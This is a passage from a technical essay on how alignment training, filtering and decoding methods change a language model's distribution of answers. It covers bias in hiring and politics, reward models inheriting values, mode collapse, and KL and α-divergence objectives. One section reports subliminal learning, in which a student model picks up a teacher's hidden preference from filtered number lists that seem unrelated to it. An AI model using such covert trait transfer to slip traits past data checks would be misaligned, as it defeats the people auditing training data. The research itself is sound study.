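All three gaps have the same direction before and after training, which could mean that training amplified inherited biases. But training also made the models 3.4 to 4.5 times as sensitive to qualifications. The weight on being female or Black grew somewhat more than that, by a factor of about five, while the weight on disability grew less, by a factor of two and a half. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to the importance of qualifications, although it grew in absolute terms. The base models hardly responded to the profiles at all, so a small bias in a base model may mean only that the model is bad at the task.

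These gaps also change between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed in the candidate's name. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no significant gap. The paper suggests that successive rounds of alignment training caused the change. Without results from the base models, this is a conjecture, because the pretraining data also changed.

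### Slant and framing in acceptable answers

Framing is harder to measure than a choice of pronoun or candidate. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for consistent differences between responses to male and female names. GPT-4o rated stories for women as using more character emotions in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference, and stories for men as slightly darker in 51.8%. Differences this small can't be noticed in a single story. Human raters often disagreed with GPT-4o about stylistic features, and the researchers treat this analysis as a demonstration of the method.

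A larger difference appeared when Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender in the prompt. They measured how much the stories in a set varied in content. After every stage of post-training, the stories about men were more varied than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and was no longer significant after the later stages. A model can describe women's working lives more uniformly than men's without writing an objectionable sentence, and much of the difference here arose during post-training.

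Political slant is similar, because two readers can defend opposite answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described disputes between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked models which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that any bias toward the first option would cancel out. They tested seven base models from seven companies, along with their chat versions.

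Six of the base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had log-odds of −0.15 in favour of China, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the paper describes its pretraining data as mainly Chinese. The chat version had log-odds of +2.91, which multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 21. A filter could cause this shift only by accepting pro-China answers about 21 times as often as other answers. All three Western companies' models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese companies' models moved towards it.

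This result depends largely on Qwen. None of the other Chinese chat models significantly favoured China, and although six of the seven models moved in their maker's direction, that could easily be chance. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have a latent preference that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Still, the study shows a clear case of a slant that filtering the base model's answers would not have produced.

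*The Neutral Mask* (2026) comes closer to finding a latent preference. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that alignment made the answers look neutral while leaving the model's internal partisan structure intact. The two findings are compatible, because a model can represent both sides of a dispute internally without favouring either in its answers. Further training can bring out one side.

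*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained models towards left-wing or right-wing views. Their stated positions moved as intended in every language tested. But when the researchers asked for an opinionated summary, almost all the models still leaned left, including most of those trained towards the right. The models had leaned left before this training, so some of the original slant remained despite the attempt to reverse it.

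*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the slant comes partly from the standard for acceptable answers, because the norms developers use to judge answers correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, even a model restricted perfectly to acceptable answers would have some political slant. The argument is about principles and does not measure how much of the slant they explain. These political studies measured models' positions but did not test whether slanted answers change readers' opinions.

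### Reward models with inherited values

The reward model that scores outputs during alignment training may also have inherited biases, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the same developer's Llama-based model favoured "Freedom", although both were trained on the same human judgements.

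Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement, while those for Llama-based models included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and of the pretrained models they were built from, which makes this one of the clearest cases of inheritance.

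They then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early and then stopped closing, but with more data, at around 100,000 comparisons, it largely disappeared. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons, and another team's models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, kept a large gap after more than 630,000. The main tests used single-word answers, although related work has found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

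An inherited preference in the reward can compound the one in the model under training. Suppose a reward model adds k points for every nat of log-probability that an answer has under the base model, and developers use it to train that same base model. The optimum is then proportional to

p(y) × exp[k ln p(y)/β] = p(y)^(1 + k/β),

leaving aside the rest of the reward. With k = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, and odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1. The base model's preference counts once as the starting point and half as much again as a supposed human judgement. If the reward model comes from a different family, its preferences may instead pull against the first model's, as a Llama-based judge would with a Gemma model. A pass-or-fail rule built on such a reward model would do less damage, since the preference could only affect answers near the threshold.

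### Traits that pass through filtered training data

Someone could find the preferences described so far by reading enough answers. In subliminal learning, however, a model acquires a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of numbers, then discard every output that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model, without the instruction, trains on the rest. Afterwards the student often names the teacher's animal as its favourite, and may even mention it in everyday answers.

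Cloud and colleagues concluded that traits transfer through numbers only when teacher and student share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent in that case. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a second model filters out answers that hint at the teacher's preference. Traits do transfer between different models in this variant, but later readers could often find traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so the filter had not fully worked.

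The training method also affects whether a student picks up its teacher's preferences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues disagree. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student trained in the smallest low-rank setting named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully trained student only 3%. But full training also transferred the preference when they supplied far more data. Penalties that keep the student's weights close to their starting point strengthened the transfer, as did a stronger KL penalty in a related experiment that used preference pairs instead of numbers. A model that stays close to its base on the measured outputs can still change on other subjects.

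None of this happens when a filter only screens outputs. Rejection sampling does not change the model's weights, so the model's answers about animals stay the same however many number lists the filter has passed. The teacher's preference for cats may slightly affect which numbers appear, but reading those numbers does not give a person the same preference. Filtering restricts the outputs for each prompt separately, whereas training on filtered samples for one prompt can change the answers to every other prompt.

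The risk therefore depends on which model produced the training samples. If a model trains on its own unfiltered output, the initial adjustments cancel on average, because the samples already match its probabilities. Filtering that output makes acceptable answers more likely without introducing traits from outside the model. A developer who collects samples from a different version of the model, or from one given special instructions, may also transfer whatever distinguishes that version, and checking the samples one by one would not reveal it.

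### Which biases persist

Probabilities inherited from the base model persist most where the training signal does not address them, such as in open-ended writing, where many answers are equally good, and in tests that imply a social group without naming it. Bias on such tests may not disappear as models improve. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that larger models and more training data reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias, on which alignment had little effect. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases.

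If a bias remains after alignment training, that is only weak evidence that the model inherited it from its base model. Where researchers could compare a model with its base, biases in the gender of fictional workers, in hiring and in geopolitics had all grown or first appeared during alignment training. Current alignment training is therefore a poor substitute for restricting a base model to acceptable outputs, and its results cannot show what a restricted base model would be like to use.

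The content of the training data may explain some of the unevenness. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train OLMo 3 and found that 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. Examples that argued for the group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. Training also worsened the hiring penalty for disability, but not for race or gender. These data come from a single model family. Adding the missing examples and retraining the model would test the explanation directly.

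## How close filtering, decoding and reinforcement learning come to the restricted distribution

Some biases in finished models come from what developers chose to reward, and others arise because a training or sampling method does not produce the distribution its users intended. A developer who wants exactly the restricted distribution and has a perfect filter can get it by sampling repeatedly until an answer passes. Methods that need less computation produce a different distribution, and most of them change the relative odds of acceptable answers.

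### Filtering with a limit on draws

Rejection sampling needs 1/a draws on average, where a is the probability that a draw is acceptable, but any real service has to limit the number of draws. With a limit of n draws, it fails to find an acceptable output with probability (1 − a)^n. At an acceptance rate of 1%, a limit of 100 draws fails 37% of the time, and it takes a limit of 459 to bring the failure rate below 1%.

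Limiting the number of draws doesn't change the odds among a prompt's acceptable answers, because an answer that passes still follows the restricted distribution. But prompts with low acceptance rates are more likely to go unanswered. With ten draws, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 50% goes unanswered 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with an acceptance rate of 1% goes unanswered 90% of the time.

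### Returning the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. If the score is only pass or fail and the program breaks ties at random, this is the same as filtering with a limit of n draws. The passing answers are independent draws from the restricted distribution, so one picked at random from among them also follows that distribution.

Selecting answers by a graded score changes the relative odds of acceptable answers, as it did when Xu and colleagues returned the least toxic of ten texts. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. If a fraction u of the base model's answers score lower than an answer y, and no two answers tie, this multiplies the probability of y by about n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n,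 or 1.40 nats for ten samples.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose the base model gives the user who is panicking about a presentation the blunt reply 90% of the time and the sympathetic one 10%. If the sympathetic reply scores 0.001 higher, best-of-ten returns the blunt one only when all ten drafts are blunt, which happens 35% of the time. Under exponential tilting at β = 0.1, the same gap would change the odds by only 1%.

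### Masking forbidden tokens

A program that filters drafts can save time by abandoning a draft as soon as it breaks the rule, and this doesn't change the distribution of outputs if the program starts again from the first word. Going back only one word and choosing another is faster, but it produces a different distribution. This faster method amounts to token masking, in which the program, before each draw, gives zero probability to every token that would make an acceptable ending impossible and rescales the other probabilities.

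Suppose a form accepts only names from a list of hospitals. The base model opens with "The" in 90% of drafts, but only 1% of those are a listed name, "The Royal Infirmary", and the rest are ordinary sentences. The other 10% of drafts open with "Saint" and always finish as a listed name. The acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, so under the restricted distribution "The" opens 0.009/0.109, or 8.3%, of the answers. Masking permits both openings because either can lead to a listed name, so it leaves "The" at 90% and then forces all of those drafts to continue as "The Royal Infirmary".

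By the group-share formula, the correct probability for a next token t is p(t) × a_t / a, where a_t is the acceptance rate of drafts that continue with t and a is the acceptance rate before t is chosen. Masking treats a_t as 1 whenever it is above zero. It divides a complete answer's base probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, so different answers are scaled by different factors. In the example, masking multiplies the probability of the Royal Infirmary by 100 and leaves the probabilities of the other hospitals unchanged. The masked distribution is 4.1 nats from the base model, compared with 2.2 for the restricted distribution.

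Masking exactly reproduces the restricted distribution when, at each step, every permitted token has the same chance of leading to an acceptable output. It also needs a rule that a program can check on unfinished text, so it works much better for enforcing file formats than courtesy or accuracy.

Correcting the odds under a formal grammar is called grammar-aligned decoding. This is difficult because a_t depends on all the possible endings, which are far too many to list. Parys and colleagues' adaptive rejection sampling records each continuation that fails and removes its probability from later draws. The samples remain exact, and the acceptance rate rises as the record grows.

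*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts from an acceptable draft and repeatedly proposes another, using the base model's probabilities to decide whether to swap. If masked drafts serve as the proposals in the hospital example, the program always accepts a proposed swap from "The" to "Saint" and accepts the reverse swap 1% of the time. After many rounds, the probability of "The" settles at the correct 8.3%. If the program stops early, it still returns a listed name, but with odds between the masked and the exact ones.

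Ordinary decoding settings can also shift probability toward likelier words. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 9 to 1 between two next words become 39 to 1, even without a filter or further training.

### Forward and reverse KL

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that a single sample is more likely to be acceptable. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small KL penalty, the optimum is close to the restricted distribution. But real training doesn't reach the optimum, and what the model loses during training depends on how the objective measures the model's distance from it.

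Let q be the trained model. The forward KL divergence, KL(p_A‖q), averages over answers from the restricted distribution p_A, so it is large when q gives some of those answers far too little probability. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p_A), averages over answers from q. An answer that q never gives does not appear in that average, so omitting it adds little to the divergence.

In the surgeon example, a model that writes only acceptable biographies of men has a reverse KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the restricted distribution and an infinite forward KL divergence. A model that keeps the correct odds but writes unacceptable biographies 5% of the time has a forward KL divergence of 0.05 nats and an infinite reverse KL divergence.

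KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence to its optimum, p_β. This objective is mode-seeking: it favours a model that covers a few likely kinds of answer well over one that covers everything with some mistakes. Forward and reverse KL would both be zero if a model matched the target exactly, so the choice between them matters only because a neural network has limited flexibility and finite training.

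Kruszewski and colleagues name the restricted distribution as the ideal target for training a model on problems with checkable answers. They blame the usual loss of variety on the reverse KL divergence, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues locate the collapse in the target. To move between the two directions they use the α-divergence,

D_α(q, p_A) = [1 − Σ q(y)^α × p_A(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)],

which approaches the forward KL divergence as α goes to 0 and the reverse as α goes to 1. They illustrate it with a base model that has three answers, of which the filter accepts the first and third. The target gives each of those two a probability of one half.

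| Probabilities of the three answers | Forward KL | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% (base model) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

The forward KL divergence ranks the untrained base model first because that model covers both good answers evenly, even though it is wrong a third of the time. Divergences close to the reverse KL give the two lopsided models by far the best scores, and those two scores are almost equal.

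Kruszewski and colleagues explain this by splitting the divergence in two. If s is the share of acceptable answers under q, and q_A is q restricted to those answers, then

D_α(q, p_A) = (1 − s^α) / [α(1 − α)] + s^α × D_α(q_A, p_A).

The first term penalizes unacceptable answers, and the second penalizes wrong odds between acceptable ones. As α approaches 1, only the first term grows without limit. For the 80-10-10 model at α = 0.99, it contributes 10.0 of the total 10.3, so the odds between acceptable answers matter little except when comparing cases where the first term is equal.

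### Theorem proving with a chosen divergence

The training method, α-DPG, samples answers from the model under training and gives each a score of

(p_A(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1,

capped at 10. It then makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely. These are the scores for three kinds of answer:

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, a quarter as likely as under the target | 3 | 1.83 | 0.0014 |
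| Acceptable, four times as likely as under the target | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.0014 |
| Unacceptable | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At low α, a good answer that the model gives too rarely gets a much higher reward than one it gives too often. At α = 0.999, the two rewards are practically equal, and the score reduces to an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Calculating p_A requires the acceptance rate, which the program estimates from four attempts at each problem. Using 128 attempts instead gave no clear benefit.

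Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They started from the seven-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which had already been fine-tuned on Lean, so the relevant odds are those of a reference model. They trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once.

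| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

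GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. Without a penalty, it made single attempts much more reliable, but the model solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the starting model. Training at α = 0.25 improved reliability less, but the model solved four more problems than the starting model, a small difference on a test of this size. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 made single attempts more reliable but reduced the number of problems solved.

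None of these models is close to the restricted distribution, which would have a pass@1 of 100% on every problem the starting model can solve at all. Pass@256 is also the success rate of rejection sampling with a limit of 256 draws. So when Lean is available to check answers, rejection sampling from the untrained model gives a practically exact sample from the restricted distribution on 86.5% of the problems. Trained models need fewer draws to produce a correct answer, but their samples follow the restricted distribution less exactly.

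The entropy of the earlier results cited in each model's proofs, a measure of their variety, was 4.14 for the starting model, 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.60 after GRPO. On one problem examined closely, the model trained with GRPO produced the same proof 16 times, and the starting model already gave that proof a high probability. The entropy figures cover all attempted proofs, including failed ones, so they don't measure the variety of correct proofs alone.

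Low values of α made training unstable unless the scores were capped. The experiments cover one task and one starting model, and they do not show whether reverse KL leads to a worse final optimum or only to a worse path through training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during a run.

A simpler way to use the forward KL divergence is to sample answers from the base model and train on the ones that pass the filter. As with filtered training data, the result is exact only if the fit is perfect, and the model may overfit to a finite pool of samples.

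### Why common answers pull ahead

Even without a KL penalty, nothing in a pass-or-fail reward favours a collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows how one happens anyway. It treats each possible outcome as having its own adjustable score, from which the model's probabilities follow, and lets training move the scores smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

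d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i × (r_i − r̄) − p_j × (r_j − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. For two acceptable answers with a reward of 1 each, this becomes (1 − s) × (p_i − p_j), where s is the share of acceptable answers. The likelier answer gains on the other simply because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. The paper's abstract says that the log-odds move linearly with the difference in reward, which would leave equally good answers alone. The theorem itself contains the probabilities, and they drive the collapse.

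The same equation gives the size of the effect for the surgeons if we treat acceptable biographies of men, acceptable biographies of women and unacceptable biographies as three outcomes. The odds in favour of men start at 3.5 to 1 and rise to about 12.6 to 1 when 99% of the biographies are acceptable, and to about 38 to 1 at 99.9%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence slows as the failures disappear, because the factor 1 − s shrinks, although the paper describes it as exponential.

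The paper also says that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still expected return. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective keeps the base model's odds. The result therefore applies to training without a penalty, or with one too weak to restore those odds before training ends.

To prevent this collapse, the paper divides each reward by how often its outcome appears among the current samples. In a test on a grid with four equally good peaks, ordinary GRPO settled on one peak, while the corrected version found all four. But the correction is designed to make probabilities proportional to reward, which would give the surgeons an even split, so its target differs from the restricted distribution.

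d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extend the analysis to problems with several correct solutions. In their idealised model, the correct solution that is likeliest at the start eventually takes all the probability. Rare solutions also become hard to recover. If a solution has a probability of 0.1% and training draws 16 attempts at a time, the solution appears in only 1.6% of the batches, and training cannot reinforce what it does not sample.

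They tested for this with five kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph and choosing ingredients under dietary limits. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so a reworded answer doesn't count as a different solution. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, lowered this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons across three reinforcement learning methods. On one set of 128 programming problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

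With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, a smaller Qwen model kept nearly all its variety on the ingredient puzzles, as the theory predicts, and still solved 82.5% of them within eight attempts. On algebra puzzles, it solved only 20.7% with the same penalty. At the optimum, a penalty that strong multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most 28, so a success rate of 1% on a problem would rise only to 22%. d'Aliberti and colleagues did better on the algebra puzzles by storing one example of each solution found and rehearsing them all equally, although equal rehearsal also pulls the model away from its original odds.

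Larger models also show little variety on these puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, coloured the harder graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the answers had been spread evenly over the known solutions, about 19% would have matched. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare this with the base model, which may already have produced one answer to each problem far more often than the others.

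### Variety that came from mistakes

Restricting a model also removes variety among its bad answers, so a fall in overall variety does not show that it has lost good ones. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 solutions to each of a set of very hard mathematics problems from Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron models. In every family, the base models' solutions were more varied than those of the instruction-tuned versions. But the base models' wrong solutions were more varied than their correct ones and accounted for much of the total variety. In the instruction-tuned models, correct and wrong solutions differed little in variety. The study's measure of variety can rise with the number of solutions compared, so unequal numbers of correct and wrong solutions may explain part of the gap.

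Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the loss of diversity remains after wrong answers are removed. They compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B, using the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt. Exact restriction would leave the diversity among correct answers to each prompt unchanged, so any loss among them is a departure from exact restriction. On instruction-following tasks with checkable rules, 83% of the total loss remained among correct answers. The figure was 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and under 10% for another.

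Most of the narrowing happened before reinforcement learning. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
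| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The last row is only weak evidence against a collapse under reinforcement learning, because the training had not moved those models far. They scored only 50 to 61% on school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think version.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL divergence, which favours covering the whole target distribution. It still caused the largest loss of variety, because its target was a set of example answers and not the restricted distribution. The Think version's examples came from just two other models, so covering all of them preserved little variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that larger models are less varied than smaller ones after post-training but not before, and that adding fine-tuning examples reduces variety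 further. Both results make sense if fitting narrow data more closely makes a model less varied.

Stories and contested questions have no list of correct answers, so the same separation can't be made for them. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final models' stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On a collection of prompts about values and opinions, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety. Some of what disappeared was presumably bad writing, but a loss this large could also include reasonable views.

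A developer cannot repair such losses by filtering the trained model's answers, because a filter preserves that model's odds among acceptable answers. If training has moved the odds that a surgeon is male to 12.6 to 1, a perfect filter removes the remaining unacceptable biographies, but 93% of those left are still about men. In principle, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to p(y)/q(y) would restore the base model's odds, but these ratios vary so widely for long texts that nearly every draft would be rejected. Reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty is therefore liable to make the good answers that were already most probable under the base model even more likely relative to other good answers, whereas restriction would have left those odds unchanged.

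## Other ways to weight the acceptable answers

Restricting a model to acceptable answers keeps the base model's relative odds among them, but a developer could set those odds in other ways. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 90% of the base model's acceptable replies recommend coffee and 10% recommend tea. Restriction keeps the odds at 9 to 1. The developer could instead make the two drinks equally likely, follow the preferences of people who compare the replies, or follow what some population would say if asked.

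### Equal weight

The simplest rival gives every acceptable answer the same probability:

q(y) = 1/N for every answer y in A, and zero for every other answer,

where N is the number of acceptable answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, want something close to this and argue that the usual objective rules it out. Since equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged at every β, weakening the penalty never helps a rare answer catch up. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't help either. The optimum is then β × p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and equal rewards again leave the odds alone.

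They conclude that we should expect a loss of variety when the problem is solved correctly. For the drinks, "collapse" is too strong a word, because the optimum is exactly as lopsided as the reference model. The word fits better when one of two long texts is millions of times as likely as the other.

Their remedy changes the reward. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and in each training batch the program finds the good answer z to which the reference model gives the highest probability. Every good answer y then earns

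r̄(y) = r(z) + β × [ln p(z) − ln p(y)],

while rewards below the threshold stay as they were. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p(y) × exp(r̄(y)/β) = p(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The probability of y cancels, so all good answers become equally likely. At β = 0.1, a tea reply that is one ninth as likely as the coffee reply gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22. The correction also removes differences in quality above the threshold, because it gives every good answer the reward of z.

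GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, its preference for 1 cannot explain this, and training must have overshot the optimum of its objective. With the corrected reward, many runs wrote the two numbers about equally often. The correction therefore seems to counteract a training failure as well as change the target.

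In a second test, they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts, with a reward model as the judge, and then scored the answers to a set of creative questions:

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary reward | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Corrected reward, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
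| Corrected reward, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The corrected reward improved the quality of the answers and made their wording more varied, but their measured variety in meaning was no greater than after ordinary training. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last figure is clearly different. A third test, on a model that writes molecules as text, gave a similar result. On one task, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, while the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

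GX-Chen and colleagues mostly assume that equal weight is desirable. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, offer two arguments for it. One concerns the worst case, in which the correct answers that stop working after training are the ones the model gives most often. If a model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, losing the most likely one leaves a probability of only 0.3 on working answers, whereas equal weight leaves two thirds whichever answer is lost. This is a good reason to weight the answers equally if an opponent chooses which one fails. If the failure is random, every weighting of the three answers keeps two thirds on average.

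The other argument adds a small bonus for entropy, the average of −ln q(y), which rises as a model spreads its probability more evenly. The best model then weights all correct answers equally. As with a KL penalty, it gives wrong answers no probability only in the limit as the bonus shrinks to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus is sufficient. Their training method directly penalises uneven weights among correct answers. On five mathematics benchmarks and three models of up to seven billion parameters, it kept single-attempt accuracy competitive and raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points.

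A developer can also stop halfway. With a KL penalty of β and an entropy bonus of η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to

p(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp[r(y)/(β+η)].

If β and η are equal and both drinks earn the same reward, the odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

### Wordings and meanings

Equal weight over texts is not equal weight over what the texts mean. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) defines the probability of a way of solving a problem as the total probability of all the texts that use it. The same definition works for any meaning M:

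P(M) = the sum of q(y) over every text y that expresses M.

If all acceptable texts are equally likely, the probability of a meaning M, P(M), is proportional to the number of ways of wording M. A reply with 20 places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰ wordings, or about a million. A longer reply with 40 such places has about a million times as many, so its meaning is about a million times as likely. If the shorter reply recommends coffee and the longer one tea, equal weight on texts strongly favors tea, which is not what someone asking for equal treatment of the two drinks wants.

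The distinction also weakens the case against using the base model's odds. Two long texts whose meanings are about equally common can differ in probability by a factor of millions just because one contains a few unusual phrases. A target that looks collapsed when we compare single texts may still be varied in meaning.

The obvious fix is to sort the texts by meaning before weighting them. This works when a program can do the sorting, as with the puzzles d'Aliberti and colleagues used. They compared rehearsing every known solution equally with rehearsing each in proportion to how often it had been found during training. Equal rehearsal preserved more variety, most clearly on three of the five kinds of puzzle.

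In other cases, sorting the answers by meaning takes judgement, and the choice changes the result. Coffee gets 50% if all tea counts as one meaning, but 25% if black tea, green tea and mint tea count separately. The base model's odds don't depend on the sorting, because the tea replies have a total probability of 10% whether we count them as one meaning or three. Lochab and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They analyse collapse between groups of solutions that share a strategy, but their target gives equal weight to each correct output.

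### Weight by human preference

When developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, they usually assume, following the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, that a person prefers y to z with probability

exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))].

If 70% of people prefer the coffee reply, its score is higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85. Preference matching means giving the coffee reply 70% of the time and the other reply 30%.

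Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that KL-regularised training fails to do this even when the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds by the people's odds, giving 9 × 7/3 = 21. Coffee then gets 95.5% of the replies, more than either the people or the base model would give it. The work has since appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to Penn's biostatistics department, where two of the researchers work.

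No value of β gives odds of 7 to 3. The odds are 9 × (7/3)^(1/β), which is 49 to 1 at β = 0.5 and falls towards 9 to 1 as β increases. Xiao and colleagues add that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the ratings are for. On the Bayesian reading, the base model's odds and the raters' choices are both evidence about which reply is better, so when they agree, the combined preference should be stronger than either alone. But if the aim is to reproduce the split in people's tastes, the ratings already give that split, and multiplying them by the base model's odds, which reflect the training text, distorts it.

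Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. This has the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 1 from a reference model that gives every text the same probability. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), so the odds of coffee against tea are exp(0.85), or 7 to 3. They also prove that an entropy bonus is essentially the only term that gives this optimum. Its weight must be exactly one, since a weight of one half would square the odds to 49 to 9.

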